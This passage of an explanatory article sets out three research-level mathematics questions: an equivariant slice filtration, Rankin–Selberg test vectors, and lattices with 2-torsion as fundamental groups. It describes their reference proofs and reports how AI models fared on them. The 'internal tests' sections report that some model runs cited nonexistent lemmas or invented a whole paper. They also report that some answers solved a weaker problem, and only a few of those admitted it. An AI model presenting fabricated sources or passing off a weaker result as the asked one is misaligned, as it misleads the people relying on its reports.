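When $H$ acts on a finite set $T$, the set splits into orbits, each of the form $H/K$ for some subgroup $K$, with $[H:K]=|H|/|K|$ points. The set $T$ is called admissible if $K\to H$ for every orbit. Taking one coordinate for each point of $T$, letting $H$ permute the coordinates, and adding a point at infinity gives a sphere of dimension $|T|$, written $N^TS^1$. This sphere is also the norm of a circle, a product of circles indexed by $T$.

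In the solution printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, Blumberg, Michael Hill and Tyler Lawson define the $\mathcal O$-slice $n$-connective spectra as those built by gluing together spheres $N^TS^1$, where $T$ is an admissible $H$-set with at least $n$ points for some subgroup $H$ of $G$. If $H$ is smaller than $G$, they first turn the sphere into a $G$-spectrum by taking a copy for each coset of $H$. Fewer spectra qualify as $n$ grows, and these nested classes form the $\mathcal O$-slice filtration.

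The characterisation depends on a function $\chi$ from subgroups to subgroups. For each $H$, let $\chi(H)$ be the smallest $K$ with $K\to H$. There is always a smallest one. If $K\to H$ and $L\to H$, the restriction rule gives $K\cap L\to L$, and hence $K\cap L\to H$. A spectrum $E$ is then $\mathcal O$-slice $n$-connective if and only if

$$[H:\chi(H)]\cdot\operatorname{conn}\bigl(\Phi^H(E)\bigr)\;\ge\;n\qquad\text{for every subgroup }H\text{ of }G,$$

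where $\operatorname{conn}$ is the connectivity.

For $C_2$, the condition at the trivial subgroup is always that $E$ is $n$-connective when the action is forgotten. If $\mathcal O$ has no norm from $e$ to $C_2$, then $\chi(C_2)=C_2$ and the index is 1, so the geometric fixed points must also be $n$-connective. Together, these two conditions are ordinary equivariant connectivity. If $\mathcal O$ has the norm, then $\chi(C_2)=e$ and the index is 2, so the geometric fixed points need only half the connectivity, which gives the Hill–Yarnall criterion. The reflected sphere from earlier has connectivity 2 when the action is forgotten, and its geometric fixed points have connectivity 1, so it is slice 2-connective with the norm but only slice 1-connective without it.

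The table lists the cases for $C_4$, including the intermediate ones. The subgroups of $C_4$ are $e$, $C_2$ and $C_4$. The last two columns give the factor by which the theorem multiplies each connectivity.

| Norms available in $\mathcal O$ | $\chi(C_2)$ | $\chi(C_4)$ | Factor for $C_2$ | Factor for $C_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $C_2$ | $C_4$ | 1 | 1 |
| $e\to C_2$ | $e$ | $C_4$ | 2 | 1 |
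| $C_2\to C_4$ | $C_2$ | $C_2$ | 1 | 2 |
| $e\to C_2$, $e\to C_4$ | $e$ | $e$ | 2 | 4 |
| All three | $e$ | $e$ | 2 | 4 |

The bottom two rows have the same factors, so they give the same filtration even though one system has a norm that the other lacks. In general, the filtration depends on $\mathcal O$ only through $\chi$. Bao, Hazel and colleagues had already studied $\chi$ for its own sake in *Transfer systems for rank two elementary Abelian groups* (2023), calling it "Hill's characteristic function". They determined which functions can occur and showed that, among the transfer systems with a given $\chi$, one contains all the others.

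### Why the criterion holds

One direction follows from counting orbits. Geometric fixed points are compatible with gluing, so it is enough to check the inequality on the spheres in the definition. Restricting to a subgroup reduces the other cases to $H=G$. Spheres from proper subgroups have trivial $G$-geometric fixed points, so they satisfy the inequality automatically.

The remaining case is $N^TS^1$ for an admissible $G$-set $T$ with at least $n$ points. A point of this sphere is fixed when its coordinates are constant along each orbit of $T$, so the fixed points form a sphere whose dimension is the number of orbits. Each orbit has at most $[G:\chi(G)]$ points, so the number of orbits times $[G:\chi(G)]$ is at least $|T|\ge n$. For $C_2$ with its norm, for example, an admissible set of five points has at least three orbits, and $2\times3\ge5$.

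The converse starts from a spectrum $E$ that satisfies all the inequalities and has to show that the permitted spheres can build it. Blumberg and his co-authors use isotropy separation, a standard way of splitting $E$ according to which subgroups fix what:

$$E\mathcal P_+\otimes E\;\to\;E\;\to\;\widetilde E\mathcal P\otimes E.$$

Here $\mathcal P$ is the collection of proper subgroups of $G$. The spectrum on the left consists of pieces that come from restricting $E$ to proper subgroups. The theorem holds for those subgroups by induction, so the left-hand spectrum is $\mathcal O$-slice $n$-connective.

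The spectrum on the right is "geometric", meaning it retains only the information in $\Phi^G(E)$. For such a spectrum, multiplying by $N^TS^1$ has the same effect as multiplying by an ordinary sphere with one dimension per orbit of $T$. So for a layer of homotopy in dimension $k$, we can use any admissible $T$ with $k$ orbits. Choosing the one with the most points, $k$ copies of $G/\chi(G)$, puts the layer at level $k\,[G:\chi(G)]$ of the filtration, which is at least $n$ by assumption. Both ends of the sequence are now $\mathcal O$-slice $n$-connective, and the class of such spectra is closed under extensions, so $E$ is too.

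As noted in the solution, its proof has the same structure as Hill and Yarnall's. The main change is that $[H:\chi(H)]$ replaces $|H|$, and the difficult part is showing that this is the right replacement.

### The paper it belongs to

The theorem is part of "Generalized equivariant slice categories", by Blumberg, Hill and Lawson. As of December 2026, only the part that Blumberg released as his reference solution appears to be public. Besides the criterion, that part sets up the basic machinery of the new filtration. For example, suspending a spectrum raises its level by at least one, because adding a fixed point to an admissible set leaves it admissible. The tower also recovers any connective spectrum from its successive truncations.

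Hill and Yarnall had already mentioned filtrations between the Postnikov and regular slice versions, but did not pursue them. They noted that these filtrations are useful for analysing topological André–Quillen homology, an invariant of ring spectra, when the ring has only some of the norms. Blumberg's theorem provides a test for these filtrations that is as convenient as the one for the regular version, and providing this test is probably the theorem's main use in the larger project.

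### The internal tests

According to Blumberg's comments in Abouzaid and colleagues, the best answers from Gemini 3 Deep Think and GPT-5.2 Pro both had an essentially correct definition and criterion. Getting the definition right matters more here than in most of the ten questions. An answer could, for instance, define the filtration by the inequality itself and leave nothing to prove.

The proofs were weaker. Both followed Hill and Yarnall's outline, as the human proof does, but sketched or slightly garbled some of the details. Gemini's argument that the inequalities are sufficient was closer to a plan than a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro used geometric spectra without defining them. It also claimed to work in the $\mathcal O$-stable category, which Blumberg and Hill constructed in *Equivariant stable categories for incomplete systems of transfers* (2019) by restricting the additive transfer maps as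 well. The question is about the usual stable category, where only the choice of spheres depends on $\mathcal O$. After changing the setting, the model left out hypotheses that its later statements needed.

Other runs were much worse. Several cited lemmas from Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel's paper that do not exist, and one invented an entire paper and credited it with the result. Some made seriously false statements, including about which spectra the tom Dieck splitting applies to. (The splitting is a standard formula that breaks the fixed points of certain spectra into simpler pieces.)

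Blumberg told Columbia News that the models had guessed the formula, and that the published version of the proof is a bit easier than the one his question needs. The intermediate filtrations and the function $\chi$ were both already in print, which made the formula easier to guess. The models failed narrowly, as the best answers had a workable strategy but fell short in carrying it out. OpenAI included another attempt at the question among those it posted on 13 February.

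## Nelson's representation theory question, from work on L-functions (Question 2)

Paul Nelson's question is about a family of integrals that number theorists use to study L-functions. Each integral depends on two functions, and a bad choice of functions makes it zero and therefore useless. Nelson asks whether one of the two can stay the same across infinitely many cases, with only the other changing to keep the integral nonzero.

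### L-functions as integrals

An L-function is a series $\sum a_n n^{-s}$ in a complex variable $s$ that is also a product with one factor for each prime. The simplest is the Riemann zeta function,

$$\zeta(s)=1+\frac1{2^s}+\frac1{3^s}+\cdots=\prod_p\frac{1}{1-p^{-s}}.$$

In other L-functions, the numbers $a_n$ might depend on the remainder of $n$ modulo 5, or on how many solutions an equation has modulo each prime. Many of the hardest questions concern the value at $s=1/2$ (in the usual normalisation), where the series generally does not converge.

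Integrals get round this difficulty. A modular form is a highly symmetric function $f(z)=\sum a_n e^{2\pi inz}$ of a complex number $z$. Integrating it term by term along the imaginary axis gives

$$\int_0^\infty f(iy)\,y^s\,\frac{dy}{y}=\frac{\Gamma(s)}{(2\pi)^s}\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{a_n}{n^s}$$

wherever the series converges. In the simplest cases $f(iy)$ decays quickly for large $y$, and a symmetry exchanging $y$ and $1/y$ makes it decay near zero as well. The integral then makes sense for every $s$, so it defines the L-function even where the series fails.

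Modular forms belong to $\mathrm{GL}_2$, the group of invertible 2 × 2 matrices, and automorphic forms are their analogues for other groups, such as $\mathrm{GL}_n$. A Rankin–Selberg integral takes an automorphic form for $\mathrm{GL}_{n+1}$, restricts it to $\mathrm{GL}_n$, multiplies it by an automorphic form for $\mathrm{GL}_n$ and integrates the product. It factors into local integrals, one for each prime and one for the real numbers. At all but finitely many primes, the obvious choice of functions gives that prime's factor of an L-function belonging to the pair. At the other primes, the obvious choice may give zero, which makes the whole integral zero.

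### What happens at one prime

For a fixed prime $p$, the $p$-adic numbers $F$ fill the gaps between the rational numbers, as the real numbers do, but with a different notion of size, in which $p$ has size $1/p$ and high powers of $p$ are tiny. Nelson's question covers all non-archimedean local fields, but the $p$-adic numbers, the standard example, are enough to explain it. The $p$-adic integers $\mathfrak o$ are the elements of $F$ of size at most 1, and the units are those of size exactly 1.

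A representation of $\mathrm{GL}_n(F)$ is a way for these matrices to act linearly on a complex vector space. For $n=1$, the group is the nonzero elements of $F$, and an irreducible representation is a character, a function $\chi$ with $\chi(xy)=\chi(x)\chi(y)$. For example, when $p=5$, $\chi$ can equal 1 on units with remainder 1 or 4 modulo 5 and −1 on units with remainder 2 or 3.

A Whittaker model turns the vectors of a representation into functions on the group. Let $\psi(x)=e^{2\pi i\{x\}}$, where $\{x\}$ is the fractional part of a $p$-adic number, so that $\psi$ is 1 on $\mathfrak o$. The functions $V$ in the model satisfy

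$$V(xg)=\psi(x_{12}+x_{23}+\cdots+x_{n-1,n})\,V(g)$$

for every $x$ in $N_n$, the group of upper triangular matrices with 1s on the diagonal. Representations that have such a model are called generic. For $n=1$ the condition is empty, and the model contains only the multiples of $\chi$.

The conductor measures how complicated a representation is. For $n=1$, it is the smallest power $p^m$ such that $\chi$ is 1 on all units congruent to 1 modulo $p^m$, which is 5 in the example. For larger $n$, let $K_1(p^m)$ be the group of matrices in $\mathrm{GL}_n(\mathfrak o)$ whose last row is congruent to $(0,\dots,0,1)$ modulo $p^m$. The conductor is the smallest $p^m$ for which $K_1(p^m)$ fixes some nonzero vector. This vector is unique up to scaling and is called the newvector or newform (Groutides 2026, *Local newforms, Paškūnas-Stevens Whittaker functions, and explicit test vectors for GL(n)×GL(n)*).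 A representation with conductor 1 is unramified, and all others are ramified.

### One function for every representation

Let $\Pi$ be a generic irreducible representation of $\mathrm{GL}_{n+1}(F)$, and $\pi$ one of $\mathrm{GL}_n(F)$ with conductor $p^m$. Put $Q=p^{-m}$, which has size $|Q|=p^m$, and let $u_Q$ be the identity matrix of size $n+1$ with an extra entry $Q$ just above the bottom right corner. The local integral in Question 2 is

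$$\int_{N_n\backslash\mathrm{GL}_n(F)}W\!\left(\begin{pmatrix}g&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}u_Q\right)V(g)\,|\det g|^{s-\frac12}\,dg,$$

where $V$ comes from the Whittaker model of $\pi$, and $W$ from that of $\Pi$, with $\psi^{-1}$ in place of $\psi$. Nelson asks whether every $\Pi$ has a $W$ such that, for every $\pi$, some $V$ makes the integral finite and nonzero for all $s$.

The order of the choices is essential, because $W$ must be fixed before $\pi$ is chosen. If $W$ may depend on $\pi$, the problem is much easier and has a well-known solution. One can take a $V$ that is nonzero at the identity matrix, find a neighbourhood of the identity so small that $V$ and the effect of the shift are constant on it, and choose a $W$ concentrated there so that nothing in the integral cancels. But the neighbourhood has to shrink as the conductor grows, so this does not produce a single $W$ that works for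 every $\pi$. In Nelson's version $W$ stays the same, and the shift $u_Q$ depends on $\pi$ only through the conductor.

### The case n = 1

Here $V$ is a multiple of a character $\chi$, and shifting $W$ by $u_Q$ multiplies its value at $\begin{pmatrix}y&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$ by $\psi(-Qy)$. We can choose $W_0$ so that its unshifted value there is 1 when $y$ is a unit and 0 otherwise. The integral is then the average of $\chi(y)\psi(-Qy)$ over the units.

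Without the shift, it would be the average of $\chi$ alone. In the example with $p=5$ that is $(1-1-1+1)/4=0$, and the same cancellation happens for every ramified character of the units. With $Q=1/5$ the average is

$$\tfrac14\left(e^{-2\pi i/5}-e^{-4\pi i/5}-e^{-6\pi i/5}+e^{-8\pi i/5}\right)=\frac{\sqrt5}{4}.$$

The sum in brackets is a Gauss sum. For a character of conductor $p^m$, a Gauss sum of this kind has absolute value $p^{m/2}$, so it is never zero. The shift has to match the conductor; with $Q=1/25$, the average in the example would be zero again.

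### The proof for general n

The answer to Question 2 is yes. In the reference solution, printed by Abouzaid and colleagues, Nelson begins with the natural generalisation of $W_0$. On $\mathrm{GL}_n(F)$ it is nonzero only at products $xk$ with $x$ in $N_n$ and $k$ in the maximal compact subgroup $\mathrm{GL}_n(\mathfrak o)$, and it equals 1 on that subgroup up to the factors that the Whittaker condition forces. A standard theorem says that any generic $\Pi$ has a $W$ that restricts to this function, so $\Pi$ plays no further part. Matrices in $\mathrm{GL}_n(\mathfrak o)$ have determinants of size 1, so $s$ drops out too. What remains is

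$$\int_{\mathrm{GL}_n(\mathfrak o)}V(k)\,\psi(-Qk_{nn})\,dk,$$

where $k_{nn}$ is the bottom right entry of $k$. The difficulty is to find a $V$ for which this is not zero.

Nelson takes the newvector of $\pi$, scaled to be 1 at the identity, and shifts it by the diagonal matrix $d_Q$ with entries $1,\dots,1,Q$. Computing the integral directly would require values of the newvector that have no simple general formula. He avoids them with the functional equation of Roger Godement and Hervé Jacquet. For a suitable function $\phi$ on all $n\times n$ matrices and a Whittaker function $f$ of $\pi$, it states that

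$$\gamma(s,\pi,\psi)\int\phi(g)f(g)|\det g|^{s+\frac{n-1}2}dg=\int\hat\phi(g)f(g^{-1})|\det g|^{1-s+\frac{n-1}2}dg.$$

Both integrals are over $\mathrm{GL}_n(F)$, $\hat\phi$ is the Fourier transform of $\phi$, and $\gamma$ is a factor that does not depend on $\phi$ or $f$. Where an integral diverges, the equation uses its analytic continuation. The equation replaces a hard integral with one that may be easier.

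For $\phi$, Nelson uses the function that equals $\psi(-x_{nn})$ when $xd_Q^{-1}$ has entries in $\mathfrak o$, and zero otherwise. The oscillating factor $\psi(-x_{nn})$ moves the centre of the Fourier transform $\hat\phi$ from the zero matrix to the matrix with a single 1 in the bottom right corner. Because the entries in the last column of $x$ can be as large as $|Q|$, the transform confines the last row to a narrow range. Thus $\hat\phi$ equals $|Q|^n$ on matrices over $\mathfrak o$ whose last row is congruent to $(0,\dots,0,1)$ modulo $p^m$, and zero elsewhere.

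Except for the condition that the determinant be a unit, this is the definition of $K_1(p^m)$. Nelson adds this condition by including a function of the determinant, chosen so that the functional equation turns a restriction to determinants of size $|Q|$ on one side into a restriction to determinants of size 1 on the other. The right-hand side is then $|Q|^n$ times the integral of the newvector over $K_1(p^m)$. The newvector is invariant under that group and equals 1 at the identity, so it equals 1 on the whole group, and the integral is the group's volume.

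After undoing the changes of variable, the original integral is

$$c\,|Q|^{-n/2},\qquad c=\varepsilon(\tfrac12,\pi,\psi)^{-1}\,|Q|^n\operatorname{vol}K_1(p^m).$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ is never zero, and has absolute value 1 if $\pi$ is unitary, as it is in most applications. For ramified unitary $\pi$, counting the possible last rows modulo $p^m$ gives $|c|=1/(1-p^{-n})$, which lies between 1 and 2. In the example, $|Q|=5$ and $|c|=5/4$, so the formula gives $\sqrt5/4$, which agrees with the Gauss sum.

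### From an average to a single shift

Peter Sarnak used the case $n=1$ in 1985 to study fourth moments of a family of zeta functions, and Michel and Venkatesh used it again in *The subconvexity problem for GL_2* (2009). For larger $n$, an obvious candidate is the newvector of each representation, with no shift. *Test vectors for Rankin-Selberg L-functions* (Booker, Krishnamurthy and Lee, 2019) points out that this choice gives exactly the local L-factor if $\pi$ is unramified, and zero if $\pi$ is ramified.

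They remedied this by averaging the newvector of $\Pi$ over many shifts. The entry in the position of Nelson's $Q$ stays fixed, while the entries above it in the last column vary. For $\mathrm{GL}_{n+1}$ and $\mathrm{GL}_n$, the average has $|Q|^{n-1}$ terms, which is 1 for $n=1$ but 625 for $n=3$ and conductor 25. The averaging removes every matrix whose bottom row is not of the right form modulo the conductor, and a Gauss sum usually deals with the remaining entry. Nelson's Fourier transform imposes the condition on the bottom row without averaging.

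In return for the extra terms, Booker and colleagues get an integral equal to a "naive" L-factor, which is built from numerical parameters of the two representations and in many cases is the true L-factor. In the stricter usage, a test vector is a choice of functions whose integral equals the true factor. Kurinczuk and Matringe (2015), in *Test vectors for local cuspidal Rankin–Selberg integrals*, found explicit test vectors for pairs of cuspidal representations of groups of equal size, an important class. Nelson's integral is a constant, so his $W_0$ and $V$ are test vectors only in the looser sense that the integral is not zero. That is enough when one needs a lower bound on the local integral.

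Booker, Krishnamurthy and Lee had already moved the averaging from the primes to the real numbers in *New integral representations for Rankin–Selberg L-functions* (2018), for $\mathrm{GL}_3$ paired with $\mathrm{GL}_1$ or $\mathrm{GL}_2$. The choice at each prime could then stay fixed regardless of the ramification.

*Rankin–Selberg integrals of opposite conductor-one newforms* (2026) gives an explicit evaluation in one ramified case, with a nonzero value at the central point. For two ramified representations of the same $\mathrm{GL}_n$, newvectors are not known to work in general, and Groutides still averages one of the newvectors to get an explicit result for certain cuspidal pairs.

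### Subconvexity and moments

The general theory of L-functions bounds an L-function's value at $s=1/2$ by roughly $C^{1/4}$, where $C$ is the analytic conductor, which combines the conductors at all primes with a similar measure for the real numbers. The subconvexity problem is to prove a bound with an exponent below 1/4. Michel and Venkatesh solved it for $\mathrm{GL}_1$ and $\mathrm{GL}_2$ over every number field. They also illustrate the role of shifts with an example about lattices.

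Let $q$ be a large prime, and let $\chi(m)$ be 1 if $m$ is a nonzero square modulo $q$, −1 if it is not a square and 0 if $q$ divides it. Subconvexity for the L-function of $\chi$ essentially amounts to showing that $\chi(1)+\chi(2)+\cdots+\chi(M)$ is much smaller than $M$ when $M$ is about $\sqrt q$. For each integer $x$, let $\Lambda_x$ be the lattice in the plane generated by $(1,x)/\sqrt q$ and $(0,q)/\sqrt q$. As $x$ increases, upper triangular matrices like $u_Q$ move $\Lambda_x$ around a closed curve in the space of all lattices of area 1. Counting the nonzero points of $\Lambda_x$ in a small square, multiplying by $\chi(x)$ and adding over all $x$ modulo $q$ gives the square of a character sum of the required length. This character sum is therefore small if the lattices for square $x$ and for non-square $x$ are both spread evenly through the space.

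In Abouzaid and colleagues, Nelson explains that he wanted a single shift because it turns a problem about L-functions into one about equidistribution. With his lemma, the automorphic form for the larger group is a fixed form moved by one matrix, so results about how such translates spread out can apply to it. An average over hundreds of shifts doesn't have this simple description.

Keeping $W$ fixed also helps with moments, which are averages of powers of L-functions over a family. One can integrate the squared size of the translated form over the smaller group and expand the result in automorphic forms for that group. Each $\pi$ in the family then contributes the squared absolute value of its L-function times a weight, and a lower bound on the local integral keeps the weight from being too small. If $W$ changed with $\pi$, there would be no single function to expand. In *Regularized spectral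 expansion of a Rankin–Selberg period and moments*, Dobrowolski, Jana and Nunes (2026) follow a similar plan for two representations of $\mathrm{GL}_n$. By choosing vectors that pick out the representations whose conductor divides a given ideal, they obtain an asymptotic formula for the second moment.

A subconvex bound needs equidistribution estimates as well as test vectors, and the estimates are usually the harder part. Still, test vectors recur in Nelson's research. In *The subconvexity bound for standard L-function in level aspect* (2025), Hu and Nelson proved a bound for $\mathrm{GL}_n$ that allows the set of ramified primes to vary. It covers, for instance, a fixed L-function twisted by a character of conductor $N^2$, with $N$ coprime to the original conductor. Their test vectors require $\pi$ to satisfy a uniformity condition at each ramified prime, whereas the lemma in Question 2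 works for every generic $\pi$. Others also use Nelson's constructions. *Relative Trace Formula, Subconvexity and Quantitative Nonvanishing of Rankin-Selberg L-functions for GL(n+1)×GL(n)* (2023) takes its vectors at the real numbers from a 2021 paper of his.

Nelson's joint paper with Subhajit Jana, which is to contain the sharper form of the lemma, does not seem to be public as of December 2026. Their earlier paper on related material, *Analytic newvectors for GL_n(R)* (2019), develops a counterpart of newvector theory for the real numbers, with vectors that are approximately rather than exactly invariant.

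### The internal tests

Some of the models' answers chose $W$ after $\pi$ instead of before it, so their $W$ depended on $\pi$. A few of these included an admission that they solved only a weaker problem. A public attempt in *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) also reached the answer yes, using the newvector of $\Pi$ as $W$.

The best internal answer came from GPT-5.2 Pro. It had a suitable $W$ and correctly reduced the problem to finding a $V$ for which the integral over $\mathrm{GL}_n(\mathfrak o)$ is nonzero. Nelson uses the functional equation at this point. The model instead looked for a $V$ that would make the integrand constant wherever it was nonzero, so that no cancellation could occur.

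No such $V$ exists in general. For $n=1$ the only candidates are multiples of the character, and in the example with $p=5$ the integrand takes four different values. The integral is nonzero only because those values do not cancel completely. Nelson traced the error to a supposedly standard existence result for Howe vectors, a type of highly concentrated Whittaker function. The answer's version included a condition on where $V$ is nonzero, and that condition never holds. Multiplying a matrix by a nonzero scalar multiplies $V$ by a nonzero number, so if $V$ is nonzero at one matrix, it is also nonzero at all nonzero scalar multiples of that matrix and cannot be concentrated near it alone.

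## Weinberger's question on lattices and closed manifolds (Question 7)

Shmuel Weinberger's question is also about groups of matrices, but it belongs to topology. A uniform lattice is a kind of discrete symmetry group. Weinberger asks whether one that contains an element of order 2, such as a half turn, can be the fundamental group of a closed manifold whose universal cover has the same rational homology as a point, and the answer is no.

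### Surfaces and lattices

The elements of a space's fundamental group are the loops through a chosen point, where two loops count as the same if one can be deformed into the other. The group operation is to follow one loop and then another. On a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, a loop can go round in two directions, and the number of turns in each direction determines the loop, so the torus's fundamental group consists of pairs of integers.

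The universal cover of a space is the space unrolled until every loop can shrink to a point. For example, the torus unrolls to a plane tiled by squares, and the torus's fundamental group acts on the plane by the translations that carry tiles to tiles. In general, each element of the fundamental group except the identity moves every point of the universal cover, and identifying points that the group carries to one another gives back the original space.

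A surface with two holes unrolls to the hyperbolic plane, tiled by octagons. The surface's fundamental group is a uniform lattice in the plane's symmetry group. More generally, let $G$ be a semisimple Lie group, a continuous group whose only connected commutative normal subgroup is the trivial one. A uniform lattice in $G$ is a discrete subgroup $\Gamma$ for which the quotient of $G$ by $\Gamma$ is compact. If $K$ is a maximal compact subgroup of $G$, then $\Gamma$ acts on the symmetric space $G/K$, which is the hyperbolic plane in the surface example. This space is contractible, meaning that it can shrink continuously to a point.

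If $\Gamma$ has no torsion, no element except the identity fixes a point of $G/K$. The quotient is then a closed manifold with fundamental group $\Gamma$, and it is aspherical, meaning that its universal cover is contractible. According to *Examples of Aspherical Manifolds*, a chapter of Weinberger's book *Variations on a Theme of Borel* (2022), the sphere and the projective plane are the only surfaces that are not aspherical.

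Rotating the two-holed surface by 180 degrees about an axis that runs lengthwise through both holes gives an example with torsion. The rotation fixes the six points where the axis crosses the surface. It lifts to half turns of the hyperbolic plane, which together with the surface's fundamental group $\pi$ generate a larger lattice $\Gamma$. The quotient of the hyperbolic plane by $\Gamma$ is a sphere with six cone points. A sphere has a trivial fundamental group, so this quotient does not have $\Gamma$ as its fundamental group. If $\Gamma$ is the fundamental group of a closed manifold, that manifold must be the quotient of some other space by $\Gamma$.

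### What torsion rules out

That other space cannot be contractible. If it were, its quotient by an element of order 2 would be a finite-dimensional space with a two-element fundamental group and a contractible universal cover. Such a space has the same homology as infinite-dimensional real projective space, which is nonzero in every odd dimension, but a finite-dimensional space can have nonzero homology in only finitely many dimensions.

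This argument fails with rational coefficients. A cycle is zero in homology if it is a boundary, and zero in rational homology if some nonzero multiple of it is a boundary. For example, attaching a solid ball to a sphere by wrapping the ball's surface twice round the sphere gives a space in which the sphere is not a boundary but twice the sphere is. This space is rationally acyclic, meaning it has the rational homology of a point, but it is not contractible. In infinite-dimensional projective space, twice any cycle of positive dimension is a boundary, so it also has the rational homology of a point and the contradiction disappears.

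There was good reason to think such manifolds might exist. Closed manifolds satisfy Poincaré duality, a symmetry that matches homology in dimension $k$ with cohomology in the complementary dimension. In 1979 C. T. C. Wall asked whether every group with this symmetry is the fundamental group of a closed aspherical manifold, and Mike Davis later asked a similar question for other coefficients, including the rationals. Uniform lattices satisfy rational Poincaré duality even when they have torsion. *Existential Problems*, another chapter of Weinberger's book, calls them a very natural source of test cases. With integer coefficients, test cases are scarce because nearly all known groups with duality already come from manifolds.

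### Fowler's theorem and the missing prime

James Fowler, a doctoral student of Weinberger's, looked for obstructions. One comes from the fact that a closed manifold is equivalent, up to deformation, to a finite complex, which is a space built from finitely many cells. The Lefschetz number of a map is the alternating sum of its traces on homology. For a map of finite order on a finite complex, this number equals the Euler characteristic of the set of fixed points.

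Suppose the lattice $\Gamma$ from the two-holed surface were the fundamental group of a finite complex with a rationally acyclic universal cover. The double cover of that complex would have the same rational homology as the surface, with an involution (a map of order 2) acting on it in the same way. The involution's Lefschetz number is 6 when computed on the surface, but it has to be 0 on the double cover, because the involution there moves every point. So no such complex exists, and therefore no such manifold exists.

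This obstruction can be removed by multiplying the two-holed surface by a closed hyperbolic 3-manifold $N$. The fixed set becomes six copies of $N$, each with Euler characteristic 0, as for every closed 3-manifold. Fowler (2012) proved in *Finiteness Properties for Some Rational Poincaré Duality Groups* that a finite complex of the required kind exists whenever every component of every such fixed set has Euler characteristic 0. The lattice $\pi_1(N)\times\Gamma$ therefore has one, despite its 2-torsion. The remaining question is whether there is also a closed manifold that meets the same requirements.

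Fowler (2009) had already answered the question in the negative for odd torsion in *Poincare Duality Groups and Homology Manifolds*. If a uniform lattice in a semisimple Lie group contains an element of odd prime order, no closed manifold with that fundamental group has a rationally acyclic universal cover. The theorem also rules out rational homology manifolds, which need only have the local rational homology of Euclidean space.

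Fowler compared the hypothetical manifold with the symmetric space near a fixed point of the torsion element. There the element rotates the directions perpendicular to the fixed set, through angles $\theta_1,\theta_2,\dots$. A formula of Michael Atiyah and Raoul Bott gives a local contribution to a signature, equal up to a constant to

$$\cot(\theta_1/2)\,\cot(\theta_2/2)\cdots$$

The fundamental group of the hypothetical manifold acts without fixed points, so the contribution would have to be zero. For an element of odd order, no $\theta_j/2$ is a right angle, so the product is not zero and the manifold cannot exist. But for a half turn, every factor is $\cot 90^\circ=0$, so the method gives no contradiction. Weinberger's book therefore lists the case with only 2-torsion as open.

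Torsion alone does not exclude such manifolds, so a proof has to use that $\Gamma$ is a lattice. For any finite group, Fowler also constructed a closed manifold with rationally acyclic universal cover whose fundamental group contains it. To get torsion of order $n$, he starts with a finite complex whose fundamental group is $\mathbb Z\times\mathbb Z/n$. He thickens it inside Euclidean space into a manifold with boundary, then glues copies together along their boundaries in a pattern of reflections due to Davis. The resulting fundamental groups are much larger than $\mathbb Z\times\mathbb Z/n$, and by his theorem they cannot be uniform lattices if $n$ has an odd prime factor.

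### The argument for involutions

The reference solution, "Fowler's theorem for involutions" by Sylvain Cappell, Weinberger and Min Yan, replaces the signature contribution that vanishes with a homology class modulo 2.

They begin by simplifying the lattice. A lemma of Atle Selberg gives a map from $\Gamma$ to a finite group with torsion-free kernel $\pi$, so an element of order 2 in $\Gamma$ has a nontrivial image. The elements of $\Gamma$ that map to the identity or to this image form a subgroup of finite index, generated by $\pi$ and an involution. If $\Gamma$ were the fundamental group of a closed manifold of the forbidden kind, a finite cover of the manifold would have this smaller group as its fundamental group and the same universal cover. So it is enough to rule out the smaller group, which we call $\Gamma$ from now on.

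The quotient of $G/K$ by $\pi$ is a closed aspherical manifold $M$, and the involution acts on it by isometries with a nonempty fixed set $F$. Suppose $X$ is a closed manifold with fundamental group $\Gamma$ and a rationally acyclic universal cover. Then $X$ has a double cover $Y$ with fundamental group $\pi$ and an involution that moves every point. There is a map $f\colon Y\to M$ that induces isomorphisms on fundamental groups and rational homology.

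The degree of $f$, the number of times it covers $M$ counted with signs, must be nonzero. It could conceivably be even, in which case a proof that counts modulo 2 would fail. Weinberger (2017), in *A Fixed Point Theorem for Periodic Maps on Locally Symmetric Manifolds*, notes that the complex projective plane has self-maps of every square degree. For example, squaring its three coordinates gives a rational equivalence of degree 4.

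Cappell, Weinberger and Yan compare symmetric signatures to exclude this for $f$. In a manifold whose dimension is a multiple of 4, cycles of half the dimension intersect in points, and counting these points gives a symmetric matrix. The signature is the number of positive eigenvalues minus the number of negative ones. The symmetric signature refines this by also recording the fundamental group. A rational equivalence of degree $d$ changes the matrix by a factor of $d$. Over the real numbers, rescaling by $\sqrt{|d|}$ removes this factor except for its sign, so $Y$ and $M$ have the same symmetric signature up to sign.

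A manifold's symmetric signature comes from local information through the assembly map

$$H_m(B\pi;L(\mathbb R))\longrightarrow L_m(\mathbb R\pi),$$

where $m$ is the dimension and $B\pi$ is a space with fundamental group $\pi$ and a contractible universal cover. (Here $M$ itself will do.) The Novikov conjecture, which holds for these lattices, makes this map injective, so the symmetric signature determines the local information. Part of that information is the class that the manifold represents in the homology of $\pi$. The classes of $Y$ and $M$ must then agree up to sign, and $f$ has degree 1 or −1. The step depends on $Y$ being a manifold, since a finite complex with Poincaré duality need not have a symmetric signature that comes from local information in this way.

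The rest of the proof uses a cobordism, a manifold whose boundary consists of the two manifolds to be compared. Weinberger had used the construction in a 1987 paper. Let $Z$ be a closed manifold with fundamental group $\pi$ and an involution that acts on $\pi$ in the required way. Take $Z\times[0,1]$ and, at the end $Z\times\{1\}$, glue each point to its image under the involution, except inside a small neighbourhood of the fixed set. The glued points become interior points, so the only boundary left at that end comes from the small discs perpendicular to the fixed set, each with opposite points of its rim glued together. A disc glued in this way is a projective space, so $Z$ represents the same class in $H_m(B\Gamma;\mathbb Z/2)$ as a bundle of projective spaces over the fixed set.

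For $Y$ the fixed set is empty, so the class is zero. This also follows directly because the map from $Y$ to $B\Gamma$ factors through the double cover $Y \to X$, so the class is twice another class and therefore zero modulo 2.

For $M$ the class is not zero. In the example of the two-holed surface, it is the sum of six projective planes, one for each fixed point. In general, a result of Armand Borel shows that in dimension $m$ the homology of $F\times B(\mathbb Z/2)$ injects into that of $B\Gamma$, so the contributions from the fixed set cannot cancel. Each component of $F$ is itself aspherical, and a closed aspherical manifold always represents a nonzero class in the homology of its group. Since $f$ has odd degree, the classes of $Y$ and $M$ also have to agree modulo 2, so

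$$0=[Y]=[M]\ne0\quad\text{in }H_m(B\Gamma;\mathbb Z/2).$$

This contradiction shows that $X$ cannot exist.

### Which groups belong to closed manifolds

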